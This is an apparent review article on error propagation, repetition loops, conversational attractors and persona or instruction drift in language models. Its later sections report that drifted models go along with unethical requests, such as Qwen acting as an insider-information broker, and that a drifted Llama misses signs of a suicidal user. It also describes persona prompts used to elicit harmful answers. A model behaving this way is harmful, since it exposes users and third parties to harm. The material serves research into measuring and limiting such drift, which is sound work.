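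Two of these studies give almost opposite results for school maths. In the test by Silver and colleagues, Gemma 2 27B solved only 12.1% of problems when the start of its own solution contained an error. In Jia and Mu's test, the smaller Gemma-2-9B propagated only 3.9% of errors. Problem difficulty can't explain the difference, because both tests used the same dataset. Jia and Mu chose problems that the model had already solved, but this explains only a small part of the difference.

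A more likely reason is that the two studies planted errors differently. Jia and Mu changed a number or an operation in one step and left any earlier steps intact, so the correct figures were often still available. Silver and colleagues had a large model introduce the error within the first 100 tokens, and some of its edits altered the meaning of a phrase, for example from "60% of $5" to "60% more than $5". Such an error can redirect the whole solution. Neither study tests this explanation, but it suggests that a recovery rate describes a particular combination of model, problem and error, and can't simply be inserted into the formula ρ/(e + ρ).

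Models also have to detect an error before they can correct it. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) identifies detection as the main obstacle for four open-weight models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4. Inserting words that expressed uncertainty steered the models away from wrong solutions, but they rarely produced such words on their own. Detection is not the only obstacle, because the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when the researchers showed them where the error was.

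### When errors cause more errors

Past errors can also raise the rate of new ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied this with a task that required no planning. They gave models a dictionary that mapped five-letter words to numbers. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong.

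With independent errors and no repair, a model with accuracy p per step has an even chance of completing

H = ln(0.5)/ln(p)

steps without an error. This is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so a small gain in accuracy allows much longer tasks. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn when it answered without reasoning first. But within 15 turns, fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors, and its accuracy per turn kept falling.

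This decline could have come from the growing length of the context or from the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which they controlled the share of errors. With a completely correct history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Making models larger reduced the effect of length but not of past errors.

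Self-conditioning affects runs that could otherwise recover from an error. In the earlier illustration, it would make a run that had just returned to the right track more likely to leave it again. It can't lower the chance of a run with no errors, because it begins only after the first error.

The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models used thinking mode, in which they reason before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Training that rewards correct answers may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern, and the system removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts its reasoning afresh each turn. Models not using thinking mode also did better when the researchers removed earlier turns from the context. Asking them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

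Thinking mode prevented earlier errors from causing new ones, but the test did not require it to correct the earlier ones. If a running total is 10 too high and every later addition is right, it stays 10 too high.

### An error that neither grows nor fades

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) found that an error inserted into a model's count persisted without growing or being corrected. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed a ledger of 400 records, one per message. For each record, it had to write a counter, add two numbers and report whether the record's code had appeared before. It made no counter mistakes over 8,000 steps. Serval then raised the counter by 10 in one of the model's own answers, around step 100. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the wrong number and was still off by 10 about 20 steps later.

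When a correct reminder such as "last valid counter = 104" came before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the right number, usually within one step. Serval also tested reminders with a block of irrelevant text before each message. Over 200 steps, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs without reminders, in none with a correct reminder in each message, and in 19 with neutral text of the same length instead of the reminder.

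A single reminder was much less reliable. Serval gave one just after the first counter error in each of 15 runs. In five runs, the counter never became correct again. In four, it stayed correct until the end. In another four, it recovered for at least five steps and then failed, and in one it recovered only briefly. The last run ended too soon to judge. The sample is small, and the irrelevant text kept disrupting the counter. The reminders also came from a program that always had the correct count, and a real system may not have such a program.

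Error rates followed a different pattern in other parts of the ledger task. Errors in recognising repeated codes rose from about 0.2% of steps in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Codes from 150 or 300 records earlier could come up only late in the run, so this rise was not simply the model getting worse with time. The error rate for adding the two numbers changed little. A constant e can therefore describe even a single task poorly, because one skill may fail while another remains reliable.

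### Earlier attempts and wrong turns in conversation

A failed attempt at the same problem can be harder to recover from than errors in earlier, separate steps. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) placed failed attempts in the context of 11 models, and performance fell by 10–20% across eight reasoning tasks. The new solutions tended to contain errors similar in structure to those in the failed attempts. Neither outside feedback nor the model's own successful check removed the effect entirely. In strongly affected models, repeated attempts to improve an answer could make it steadily worse.

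This seems to conflict with the finding that thinking mode removes self-conditioning. The difference may be that a failed attempt contains a method the model can copy, while a wrong running total from an earlier turn does not.

A model that usually gets a problem right may not do so after wrong answers earlier in the conversation. *Pigeonholing* (2026) measured how well a model's usual accuracy on each problem predicted its accuracy after such answers. For Gemma 2 9B, the correlation was close to zero after ten wrong answers. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, tested on a different set of problems, it was 0.73 after two, so usual accuracy was still a fairly good guide.

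In ordinary conversations, early mistakes often begin with missing information. In 2025, Laban and colleagues turned school maths problems into conversations in which the user revealed the details one at a time. According to *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), all 15 models tested did substantially worse than when given the whole problem at once. The models tended to make assumptions about the missing details and attempt an answer too early, then failed to recover when the details arrived.

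*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* reproduced the drop, then removed the model's earlier replies from the context, leaving only the user's messages. Performance partly recovered, often in cases where the model had been confused by something it had said before. This supports the view that a model's own text helps a wrong assumption persist, but the recovery was only partial, so other causes must also contribute.

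*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) instead attributes the drop to a gap between what users mean and what models understand. It proposes using a second model to rewrite unclear messages as explicit instructions, which significantly reduced the drop. The two explanations are compatible, because an unclear message can cause the wrong assumption and the model's replies can then preserve it.

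Models can also lose a correct start in programming. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models in eight-turn conversations in which the user kept changing the requirements. Depending on the model, 40–73% of tasks lost some behaviour that had worked before. For five of the six models, the largest losses came at the second or third turn, and later turns rarely restored the lost behaviour. Each new request gave the model another chance to break the program, so not all of these losses stem from one early mistake. The desktop agents, by contrast, corrected more than half of their errors. This may be because an agent can see when an action on a screen has failed, whereas a request for a new feature gives the model no sign that an old one has stopped working.

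## Why different starts can end in the same text

The desktop agents often corrected their own mistakes, but a difference can also fade without correction when runs that began differently converge on the same phrase, topic or style, called an attractor. Attractors are probably the main reason that perturbations fade when nothing is correcting them.

A common output isn't necessarily an attractor. Suppose 80 of 100 chats with a customer-service model end with "Have a nice day". The phrase may simply be likely at the end of any chat. If it is part of an attractor, runs should move towards it over time from different starts, and they should tend to return after something pushes them away. The evidence to look for depends on what repeats:

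| What repeats | Evidence for an attractor |
|---|---|
| A phrase within one text | Each repetition makes leaving less likely, and the text tends to fall back into repetition after leaving |
| A whole text, when a model keeps rewriting its own output | Different wordings lead to the same few versions, and edited texts return to them |
| A topic or style, in new words each time | Conversations with different openings move towards it, and move back after a change of subject |

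### Repetition loops

Language models sometimes repeat a phrase until they reach the length limit. Farid ran GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, two small models, with greedy decoding for 320 tokens. Each ended in a loop for 37 of 40 prompts, and the repeated phrase was typically 22 or 23 tokens long.

Models tend to copy patterns from their context, so each repetition gives them another example to copy and makes the next repetition more likely. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) measured this effect in eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model a sentence repeated up to 200 times and recorded the probability of the next token in the pattern. By the end, a typical token had a probability of about 99.75% in the least affected model and more than 99.99999% in the most affected one.

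Farid worked out how hard such a loop is to leave. As long as the model stays in the loop, the text is fixed, so the logits at each step are fixed too. If the loop's token leads another token v by a logit margin Δ(v), the probability of staying in the loop at that step is

p = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−Δ(v)/T)),

where the sum runs over all the other tokens. The chance r of leaving during one cycle, meaning one pass through the repeated phrase, is one minus the product of these probabilities. At low temperatures, the smallest margin in the cycle matters most, and the formula simplifies to

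r ≈ m exp(−gap/T).

The gap is that smallest margin, and m is the number of tokens with exactly that margin, called exits. Physicists use the same formula for a particle that random jolts occasionally knock out of a well, where the gap is the depth of the well.

A loop gets harder to leave the longer the model stays in it. In GPT-2, the median gap grew from 0.36 in the second cycle to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. At a temperature of 0.5 and with one exit, the chance of leaving would fall from about 0.9% per cycle at a gap of 2.33 to 0.07% at 3.63. Larger gaps also make small perturbations less likely to change the text. Rounding errors like those that Du and colleagues measured almost never overcome a margin of 0.2, so they have practically no chance of changing a greedy choice when every margin in the loop is above 2.

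If the gap kept growing at a steady rate, some runs would never leave the loop at any temperature T. If the gap levels off, every run eventually leaves, after about exp(gap/T) cycles on average when there is one exit. With a gap of 5, the average is about 150 cycles at a temperature of 1 and 22,000 at a temperature of 0.5.

Farid concludes that the gap levels off. A curve that levels off fit 21 of 36 GPT-2 loops and 26 of 37 Pythia loops better than a straight line or a logarithm did. This is only modest support, because 320 tokens fit only about 14 repetitions of a typical phrase. Chen and Wang followed loops for much longer and found that in most models the preference for the loop was still rising slowly after the first few repetitions. Farid also points out that logits are bounded in practice, so the gap can't grow forever.

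Once the gap has levelled off, one can calculate the temperature at which half the runs have left after N cycles. The chance of still being in the loop is (1 − r)ᴺ, which equals one half when r is about ln 2/N. Substituting this into the formula for r gives

T_half = gap / ln(mN/ln 2).

For a gap of 5 and one exit, T_half is about 1.59 for 16 cycles and 0.85 for 256. At a temperature of 1, about 90% of runs would still be in the loop after 16 cycles, but only 18% after 256. Whether a loop looks permanent therefore depends on how long the run lasts. More exits make leaving easier, so with ten exits T_half drops to 0.92 for 16 cycles and 0.61 for 256.

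In GPT-2, the median T_half fell from 0.67 for one cycle to 0.40 for 1,024 cycles, and the formula fitted this decline closely after Farid adjusted its two constants. The close fit is expected because the formula follows almost directly from softmax. The depth of the loops and how it varies between models are more informative. Across four Pythia models from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, the median gap after levelling off rose from 3.0 to 4.8, and T_half for 16 cycles rose from 0.43 to 0.64.

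Ordinary sampling also produced loops at low temperatures. At a temperature of 0.3, 68% of GPT-2's 200-token texts and 74% of Pythia-160M's ended in a loop. At 0.5, the shares were 27% and 48%, and at 0.9 or higher, no texts ended in a loop.

The phrases GPT-2 repeated ranged from 4 to 53 tokens long, so the prompts must have led to more than one loop, and each loop attracts only some starting points.

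### Getting out of a loop

Farid used this analysis to design three controllers for GPT-2. One raised the temperature whenever it detected a loop. At a starting temperature of 0.3, this cut the share of looping texts from 68% to 6%, but 94% of texts were still more repetitive than nearly all human writing. Another deleted the text back to the first token of the loop and sampled again. This removed every exact loop at a temperature of 0.5, but 91% of texts were still repetitive.

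The last controller continuously adjusted the temperature according to how repetitive and predictable the text was. Between 21% and 83% of its texts were coherent, meaning neither too repetitive nor too improbable. With a fixed temperature of 0.8 and no controller, 82% were coherent.

Farid's explanation is that the context contains the loop, while the controllers change only the randomness. This fits the first controller well, because it raises the temperature but leaves the repeated phrases in the context. It fits the second less well, because that controller deletes the repeated text. Perhaps GPT-2 writes repetitively at such low temperatures, even outside exact loops. At a fixed temperature of 0.6, fewer than a quarter of its texts were coherent.

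Some sampling methods can remove every exit from a loop. Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens needed to reach a set total probability, such as 90%. If the token that continues the loop has a probability of at least 90%, it is the only one left. Chen and Wang found that, depending on the model, this setting left no exit in 71–100% of their test phrases during the last ten repetitions they measured. Without a cut-off, there was always an exit, but an exit with a tiny probability hardly helps in practice. With default settings, Llama-3.1-8B looped to the length limit in 54 of 360 structured outputs, such as tables and lists. It still did so in 40 at the same temperature with no cut-off.

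A penalty on repeated tokens can help, but a penalty of fixed size stops working once the model's preference for the loop exceeds it. Chen and Wang designed one that grows exponentially each time the same continuation occurs. They added it to DRY, an existing penalty that can stop growing when the repeated text contains line breaks or quotation marks. Of 1,800 structured outputs from five models, 150 looped until they reached the limit with DRY alone, and none did with the added penalty. The new penalty depends on the repetition in the context, which may be why it worked when changing the temperature had not. Both versions also blocked most of the repetition that users had asked for.

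A model can also get stuck without repeating itself exactly. Farid gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, 18 school maths problems and up to 1,024 tokens for each. At a temperature of 0.2, it ran out of tokens on 13 of them. It kept returning to the same step in slightly different words, but none of these texts contained an exact loop. It reached an answer on 28% of the problems at 0.2 and on 61% at 0.6, the temperature its developers recommend.

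### Texts that alternate

When a model repeatedly rewrites its own output, an attractor can be a cycle between whole texts. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds. In each round, the model saw only its previous paraphrase and the instruction, so if two runs reach the same sentence, their earlier differences can have no further effect. The comparison with a marble in a bowl therefore works better here than in ordinary generation.

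One might expect a sentence to pass through many different wordings, but it usually settled into alternating between two. In one example, GPT-4o-mini wrote in rounds 7 and 9 that a Senate procedure "serves as a safeguard", and in round 8 that it "acts as a protection". Wang and colleagues measured this pattern with the score

τ = 1 − average of d(T(i), T(i−2)),

where T(i) is the text after round i and d is the number of character edits needed to turn one text into the other, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The score was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. A text that hardly changed at all would also score close to 1, so the score alone doesn't show alternation. The clearer evidence is that texts resembled the version from two rounds earlier more than the one just before.

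The cycle probably has two steps because if B is a paraphrase of A, then A is also a paraphrase of B. The model has to use new wording each round, so it can't repeat the version it is most likely to produce, but it can return to that version in the next round. When Wang and colleagues also gave the model the previous version and asked for a paraphrase that differed from both the current and previous ones, it cycled through three versions.

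They also tried to break the two-step cycle. Raising the temperature made the texts differ more, but they kept alternating until they became nonsense. Choosing one of four prompts at random in each round did not stop the cycle, nor did rotating among four models. Different models therefore seem to prefer similar wordings. Other changes weakened the cycle:

| Change | τ without the change | τ with the change |
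|---|---|---|
| A detailed prompt asking for more varied grammar | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Replacing 5% of the text with synonyms each round | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Inserting or deleting words, 5% of the text each round | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Swapping words, 5% of the text each round | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The average distance between a text and its direct paraphrase was 0.68, equivalent to a score of 0.32. Even with swapped words, texts stayed much closer than that to their versions from two rounds earlier. These edits come closest to testing whether a text returns after a perturbation, but the edits themselves may account for part of the fall in the score.

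The score compares texts only within one run, so it doesn't show whether two wordings of the same sentence would end in the same cycle. Wang and colleagues also made convergence more likely by sampling ten paraphrases in each round and keeping the most probable one. Choosing a paraphrase at random instead reduced the alternation.

Other reversible tasks gave similar results, with scores of 0.86 for polishing a text, 0.83 for clarifying it and 0.65 for making informal writing formal. Translating back and forth between two languages scored 0.87. The task itself requires the alternation, so the notable result is how little the text in each language changed.

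### Conversations between models

A conversation can settle into a style even when no sentence recurs. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one supporting a statement and the other opposing it. In some debates, both sides were copies of the same model (self-play). The researchers represented the meaning of each message as a list of 384 numbers, then subtracted the average for the topic. The resulting numbers mainly reflected the models' style of debate rather than the topic.

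Self-play debates began in roughly the same region of this space and gradually moved apart, each towards a region typical of its model. The same happened when both copies of the model had a neutral role instead of opposing ones. The researchers also repeated selected debates with three random seeds, and the repeats ended in similar regions.

Ko and Geiping measured how distinct these regions were with a separation score. They divided the average squared distance between a model's final messages and those of the nearest other model by the average squared distance of the model's final messages from their own centre. All eight models in this comparison scored above one, from 1.50 to 4.08, which the researchers took as evidence of separate regions. But the score is always above one, because the numerator equals the denominator plus the other model's spread and the squared distance between the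 two centres. Two models with the same centre and spread would score 2, and five of the eight scores were about 2 or lower. The gradual separation and the repeated runs are better evidence that each model has its own attractor.

Models ended up at different endpoints when they talked to another model instead of to themselves. Across 17 pairings, the two models finished 23.6% closer together on average than they did in self-play. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano finished 68% closer, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash finished slightly further apart. Most models therefore kept much of their own style even after 20 turns with a different partner.

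The influence was often one-sided. On average, GPT-4.1 nano moved 67% of the way from its usual endpoint towards its partner's, but Claude Haiku 4.5 moved 27%. These figures may be too high, because reruns of a debate end at different points. If a model's self-play run happened to end unusually far from its partner's region, its next run would tend to end closer even without any influence. Models also moved off the line between the two endpoints, by about 80% of the distance between them, so they weren't simply averaging their styles.

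Two models can become similar in style and still disagree. Ko and Geiping used another model to rate specific traits in the messages. Claude Haiku made the most comments about the conversation itself, and its partners made more of them with it than with copies of themselves. But in their opinions, Grok kept its strong support for the statement throughout, while GPT models assigned to oppose it became more supportive.

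A partner influences the model at every turn, so these results show how well the model's style holds up under continued pressure, but not whether it would return to its usual style once the pressure stopped.

### The "spiritual bliss" pattern

A well-known example comes from Anthropic's May 2025 report on tests of Claude Opus 4. When two copies of the model talked freely, they tended to reach what Anthropic called the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. According to Ko and Geiping's summary, more than 90% of conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols.

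One possible explanation is that each copy replies in a slightly stronger version of its partner's tone. If every reply made the tone 10% stronger, 30 replies would make it about 17 times as strong. The same small initial tendency would grow this way in every conversation, so the conversations would end with similar text.

Later Claude models end their conversations differently. For its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns with each of several models, using different phrasings of an instruction to act freely. These are some of the endings it found:

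| Model | Ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | "Spiritual bliss" | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Circular talk about being unable to end the conversation | 55% |

The bliss pattern did not appear in any model from the 4.5 generation onwards. Consciousness was the main subject in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5% of those by Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Claude Haiku 4.5 most often talked about the conversation itself, as it did in Ko and Geiping's debates.

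*Worldviews in Large Language Models*, by Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), nevertheless reports the pattern in newer models. They ran five 60-message conversations with each of seven models. Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached "spiritual bliss" within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

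The results for Sonnet 4.5 probably differ because the definitions of bliss differ. Anthropic looked for long runs of capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji. Lopez-Sola and colleagues counted any conversation that reached a spiritual or meditative phase or shrank to symbols, so they might count an exchange of single emoji as bliss. The instructions to the models also differed.

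Neither experiment varied the start much. Lopez-Sola and colleagues began every conversation with "Hello!", and Anthropic's instructions all meant about the same thing. A human user would also keep bringing in new material, so these endings are weak evidence about persona drift in ordinary use.

### Which attractor, and where within it

Runs can converge on an attractor and still be sensitive to small differences. A tiny disturbance can change next month's weather, but winters are still colder than summers. Similarly, two conversations between copies of Mythos Preview can share almost no sentences and still both end in circular talk about saying goodbye. In Jones's continuous loop, an extreme case, the internal states moved chaotically while the text repeated exactly.

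An early difference can therefore affect which attractor a run reaches, where the run is within it, or both. Suppose two paraphrasing runs have reached the same attractor and alternate between versions A and B, but one run is a round ahead. One produces A, B, A, B and the other B, A, B, A, so their texts differ in every round, and the difference neither grows nor fades.

With random sampling, an early change soon stops being useful for predicting a conversation's exact wording, because every later draw changes the wording too. The early change may still affect how the conversation ends. Mythos Preview's most common ending accounted for 55% of its conversations, and the rest ended differently under nearly the same instructions. Anthropic's figures don't show whether the opening, an early reply or a chance event near the end made the difference. Resampling from just before and just after each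 reply, as in the search for forking tokens, could help identify the cause.

A run does not always stay in the first attractor it enters. In one of Farid's GPT-2 runs at a temperature of 0.55, the text entered a loop, stayed there for more than a hundred tokens, left it, and later did the same with another loop. In the song recommendation experiment, by contrast, early choices had a lasting effect because every later agent could see the counts.

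## How persona and instructions drift in long conversations

Most deployed chatbots have a role, which the developer usually describes in the system prompt, a text that comes before the user's first message. Persona drift is a systematic change away from the character a model is supposed to have, such as a patient tutor, and instruction drift is the same kind of change away from a rule it is supposed to follow, such as replying in French or, in the earlier railway example, not selling anything.

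Drift can follow at least three curves. It can grow steadily, by the same amount each turn. It can be a random walk, in which every turn adds a random step and nothing pulls the model back, so the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of turns. Or it can approach a plateau, where a restoring force balances whatever pushes the model away. These curves are easy to confuse in short conversations. Suppose all three have reached a distance of 1 after 8 turns:

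| Curve | After 8 turns | After 32 turns | After 128 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Random walk | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Plateau (a fifth of the remaining gap closes each turn) | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Most of the experiments below last 6 to 28 turns, which is barely long enough to tell the curves apart. The average over many conversations also helps. In a random walk, conversations move in different directions, so the spread grows but the average stays the same. A falling average therefore suggests something more than a random walk, unless the model starts at the top of the scale and can only move down.

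### Drift within eight rounds

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other for eight rounds. To test one copy at a given round, they replaced its partner's message with a fixed question and scored the answer with a short program. For example, to test the prompt "Always reply in French", they asked what to do in London as a tourist, and the program estimated the probability that the answer was in French.

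In 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B gradually stopped following its own system prompt. It also began to follow its partner's prompt, which it had never seen, so it must have picked up the behaviour from the partner's messages.

The researchers suspected attention decay, in which the system prompt gets a smaller share of the model's attention as the conversation grows. If attention were spread evenly, a prompt of P tokens would have a share of P/(P + t) after t more tokens. For a 100-token prompt, that is 50% after 100 tokens and about 9% after 1,000. The share would fall smoothly, regardless of who wrote the new tokens. But in one attention head of the smaller Llama 2 7B, the share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one reply to the next. They attribute the drops to the partner's messages, which introduce something new, whereas the model's own tokens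 resemble the context they came from.

Li and colleagues presented attention decay as a hypothesis about what causes drift, because they had shown only that the two occur together. As a possible remedy, they designed split-softmax, which raises the system prompt's share of attention from π to πᵏ, with k between 0 and 1, and scales down the rest. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%.

The researchers compared split-softmax with repeating the system prompt before the user's messages and with classifier-free guidance, which runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference. All three methods reduced accuracy on MMLU, so they were compared at equal drops in accuracy. Overall, split-softmax was at least as good as the others. It did best in the early rounds, and repetition did best in the later ones. Guidance was very effective in the first round but not afterwards.

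The success of split-softmax doesn't prove that attention decay causes drift. Turning up the heating warms a room whatever made it cold.

### Whether the model forgets its instructions

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured how long a prompt affects a model's hidden states. Xiang gave small models two different prompts followed by the same human-written text, so any remaining difference in the hidden states had to come from the prompts. Beyond the first few layers of trained models, this difference shrank roughly as a power law, t^(−α) after t tokens, with α between about 0.55 and 0.7. With α = 0.6, the difference after 1,000 tokens is about a quarter of what it was after 100. This agrees with the earlier evidence that differences in hidden states don't keep growing while two texts stay the same.

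Xiang also found evidence that dilution is a cause. Early in a model's training, adding a bias to offset the prompt's shrinking share of attention stopped the trace from fading. But attention weights alone are a misleading measure, because some tokens receive a lot of attention while carrying little information about the prompt. So the prompt's influence may not have stayed level within each reply, even though Li and colleagues found that its share of attention did.

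A fading trace doesn't necessarily lead to drift either. If the system prompt asks for French, the early replies will be in French, and later replies can stay in French because the conversation already is. In Xiang's tests, extra attention to the instruction made models follow it better but also made them repeat it. In conversations with several turns, the improvement was only a trend.

Kruthof (2026) tested more directly whether models forget constraints, in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*. Seven models wrote research proposals that had to satisfy five to eight fixed constraints. In some conversations the user only wrote "Continue", and in others the user applied pressure with requests such as "Make it more novel". After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model to restate the constraints in a separate copy of the conversation, so the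 question could not affect later turns.

The models' last restatements of the constraints were 97.3% accurate on average. Yet under pressure, many final proposals stretched or broke a constraint even though the model had restated them all correctly. According to one judge, Claude Opus 4.6, this happened in 7.9% of GPT-5.4's conversations and 93.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's. The judge classed about nine in ten of these cases as stretches rather than clear violations.

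Pressure affected adherence more than the number of turns did. After six turns, adherence was about 0.33 points lower with pressure than with "Continue", on a scale from 0 to 4. Adherence fell at the second turn and then levelled off, but the proposals in the same conversations kept getting more complex.

Kruthof concludes that forgetting doesn't explain the broken constraints. This rules out the possibility that the model can no longer retrieve them, but not a milder form of attention decay, because a request to restate the constraints directs attention to them in a way that a request for novelty does not.

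Models can also confuse who said what. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) relabelled the conversation history for each model so that every message was clearly either its own or its partner's. When two copies of GPT-4o-mini talked, human annotators found a model slipping into its partner's role in 82% of the sampled conversations with an ordinary history and in none of those with the relabelled history. Persona drift also decreased, but less, and one of the three aspects measured showed no reliable change for DeepSeek-V3.2. Some of the drift in conversations between models may therefore come from how the software presents the history, and might not occur with a human user.

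### The Assistant Axis

Even without a system prompt, a chatbot has a default persona, usually a helpful assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction in the hidden states that shows how close a model is to this persona. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B:

1. They had each model play 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, and answer 240 questions under each of five system prompts per role.
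2. For each role, they kept the responses that another model judged to be in character and averaged their hidden states.
3. They did the same for the model's ordinary responses to these questions.
4. They subtracted the average of the roles from the average of the ordinary responses.

The result is the Assistant Axis. A reply's position on it is the dot product of the axis and the reply's average hidden state. The axis closely matched the main direction in which the roles differed (a cosine similarity above 0.71 in the middle layer). When the researchers pushed Qwen away from the Assistant end and asked it to play a debugger, it called itself Alex Carter instead of Qwen and said it was a software developer with over a decade of experience.

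Lu and colleagues then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas, with another model playing the user. The models stayed within their usual range during coding and writing tasks, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The pattern held for all three models, whichever of three other models played the user. However, *ContextEcho* (2026) reports persona drift in long coding sessions, so the stability during coding may not last.

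The user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variance in the position of the model's reply, but only 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. If each message pushed the model a certain distance from its previous position, the message should have predicted the movement well. The results fit better with the idea that the latest message largely sets the position anew each turn. Apparent gradual drift could then mostly reflect the user's messages becoming more emotional or philosophical.

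However, the latest message also contains information about the earlier conversation. A user who has written ten increasingly desperate messages will write a desperate eleventh, so this analysis can't rule out an effect of the history itself. A cleaner test would put the same message at the end of many different conversations.

In one case, a model returned after drifting. A user told Qwen to play a broker of insider information, which moved it far from the Assistant end, and it went along with unethical requests. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and Qwen gradually moved back into its usual range. When the user next asked about getting a fake passport, it refused in half of the reruns. Lu and colleagues see this as a sign of an attractor at the Assistant persona, but the ordinary requests alone may have caused the return. Conversations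 between models usually lack such requests. Ko and Geiping cite an argument that persona drift is related to the attractors in those conversations.

The further a reply was from the Assistant end of the axis, the more likely the model was to answer a harmful question in the next turn (a correlation of 0.39–0.52). The direction matters too, since models playing demons gave more harmful answers than models playing angels, although both personas are about equally far from the Assistant.

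### Capping the drift

Lu and colleagues used the axis to limit drift with a method called activation capping. At each token, it changes the hidden state h to

h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. A hidden state at position 2 moves up to 5, and one at position 7 stays unchanged. Ordinary activation steering, by contrast, adds the same vector whether or not the model has drifted.

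The researchers set τ at about the average position of the model's normal replies and capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested this with 1,100 prompts that assigned the model a persona to elicit harmful answers. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. They chose the best of many settings using these same tests, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic.

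Capping keeps the model's position within range by design, so changes in its replies are better evidence. Lu and colleagues replayed several conversations in which models had drifted. In one, Llama had failed to recognise that a simulated user was suicidal. With capping, it recognised the signs of distress and suggested that the user seek contact with other people. But the user's messages were the same in both versions, so the replays don't show how a person would have reacted to the better replies. Capping also stayed on throughout, so the replays don't show whether its effect would last after it was turned off.

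### A plateau and what it does to reminders

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift tends to level off. They measured D(t), the KL divergence between a model's next-token probabilities at turn t and those of GPT-4.1, which served as an example of a model that keeps to its goal. One task was to rewrite a passage for eight turns under fixed rules, such as a formal tone, while the user made increasingly conflicting requests, such as adding a personal anecdote. In another, the models played customers of a shop or an airline. In both, D fluctuated but did not keep growing. The researchers describe it with the equation

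D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + noise − correction,

where g is the average change without intervention and the correction is the effect of a reminder.

They don't specify g. For example, if g(D) = 0.1 − 0.2D and there is no noise, the first term pushes the model away by 0.1 each turn, and the second pulls it back more strongly the further it has gone. The two terms balance at D = 0.5, the plateau, and any distance from it shrinks by a fifth each turn.

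Suppose a single reminder lowers D from 0.5 to 0.3. Half of this effect fades after ln(0.5)/ln(0.8), or about three turns, and after ten turns D is back up to 0.48. But a correction of 0.05 every turn lowers the plateau to (0.1 − 0.05)/0.2 = 0.25.

The restoring force that keeps drift bounded pulls the model towards the plateau, not towards its original instructions, so it also makes a reminder wear off once the reminder has brought D below the plateau. If drift grew steadily or followed a random walk, it would have no limit, but a reminder's benefit would last because all later drift would start from a lower level.

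In this linear case, the average level depends on the total correction, not on how it is spaced. Correcting by 0.15 every third turn gives the same average of 0.25 as correcting by 0.05 every turn, although D then rises and falls around that average.

Dongre and colleagues tested for a restoring force by fitting a straight line to the change from one turn to the next:

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + bD(t).

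A negative slope b means that high values tend to fall and low values tend to rise. In the illustration, b is −0.2 and the plateau is −a/b. These are their estimates:

| Model | Slope without reminders | Slope with reminders | Plateau without reminders | Plateau with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.96 | −1.25 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.05 | −1.01 | 14.8 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.43 | −2.44 | 20.4 | 17.6 |

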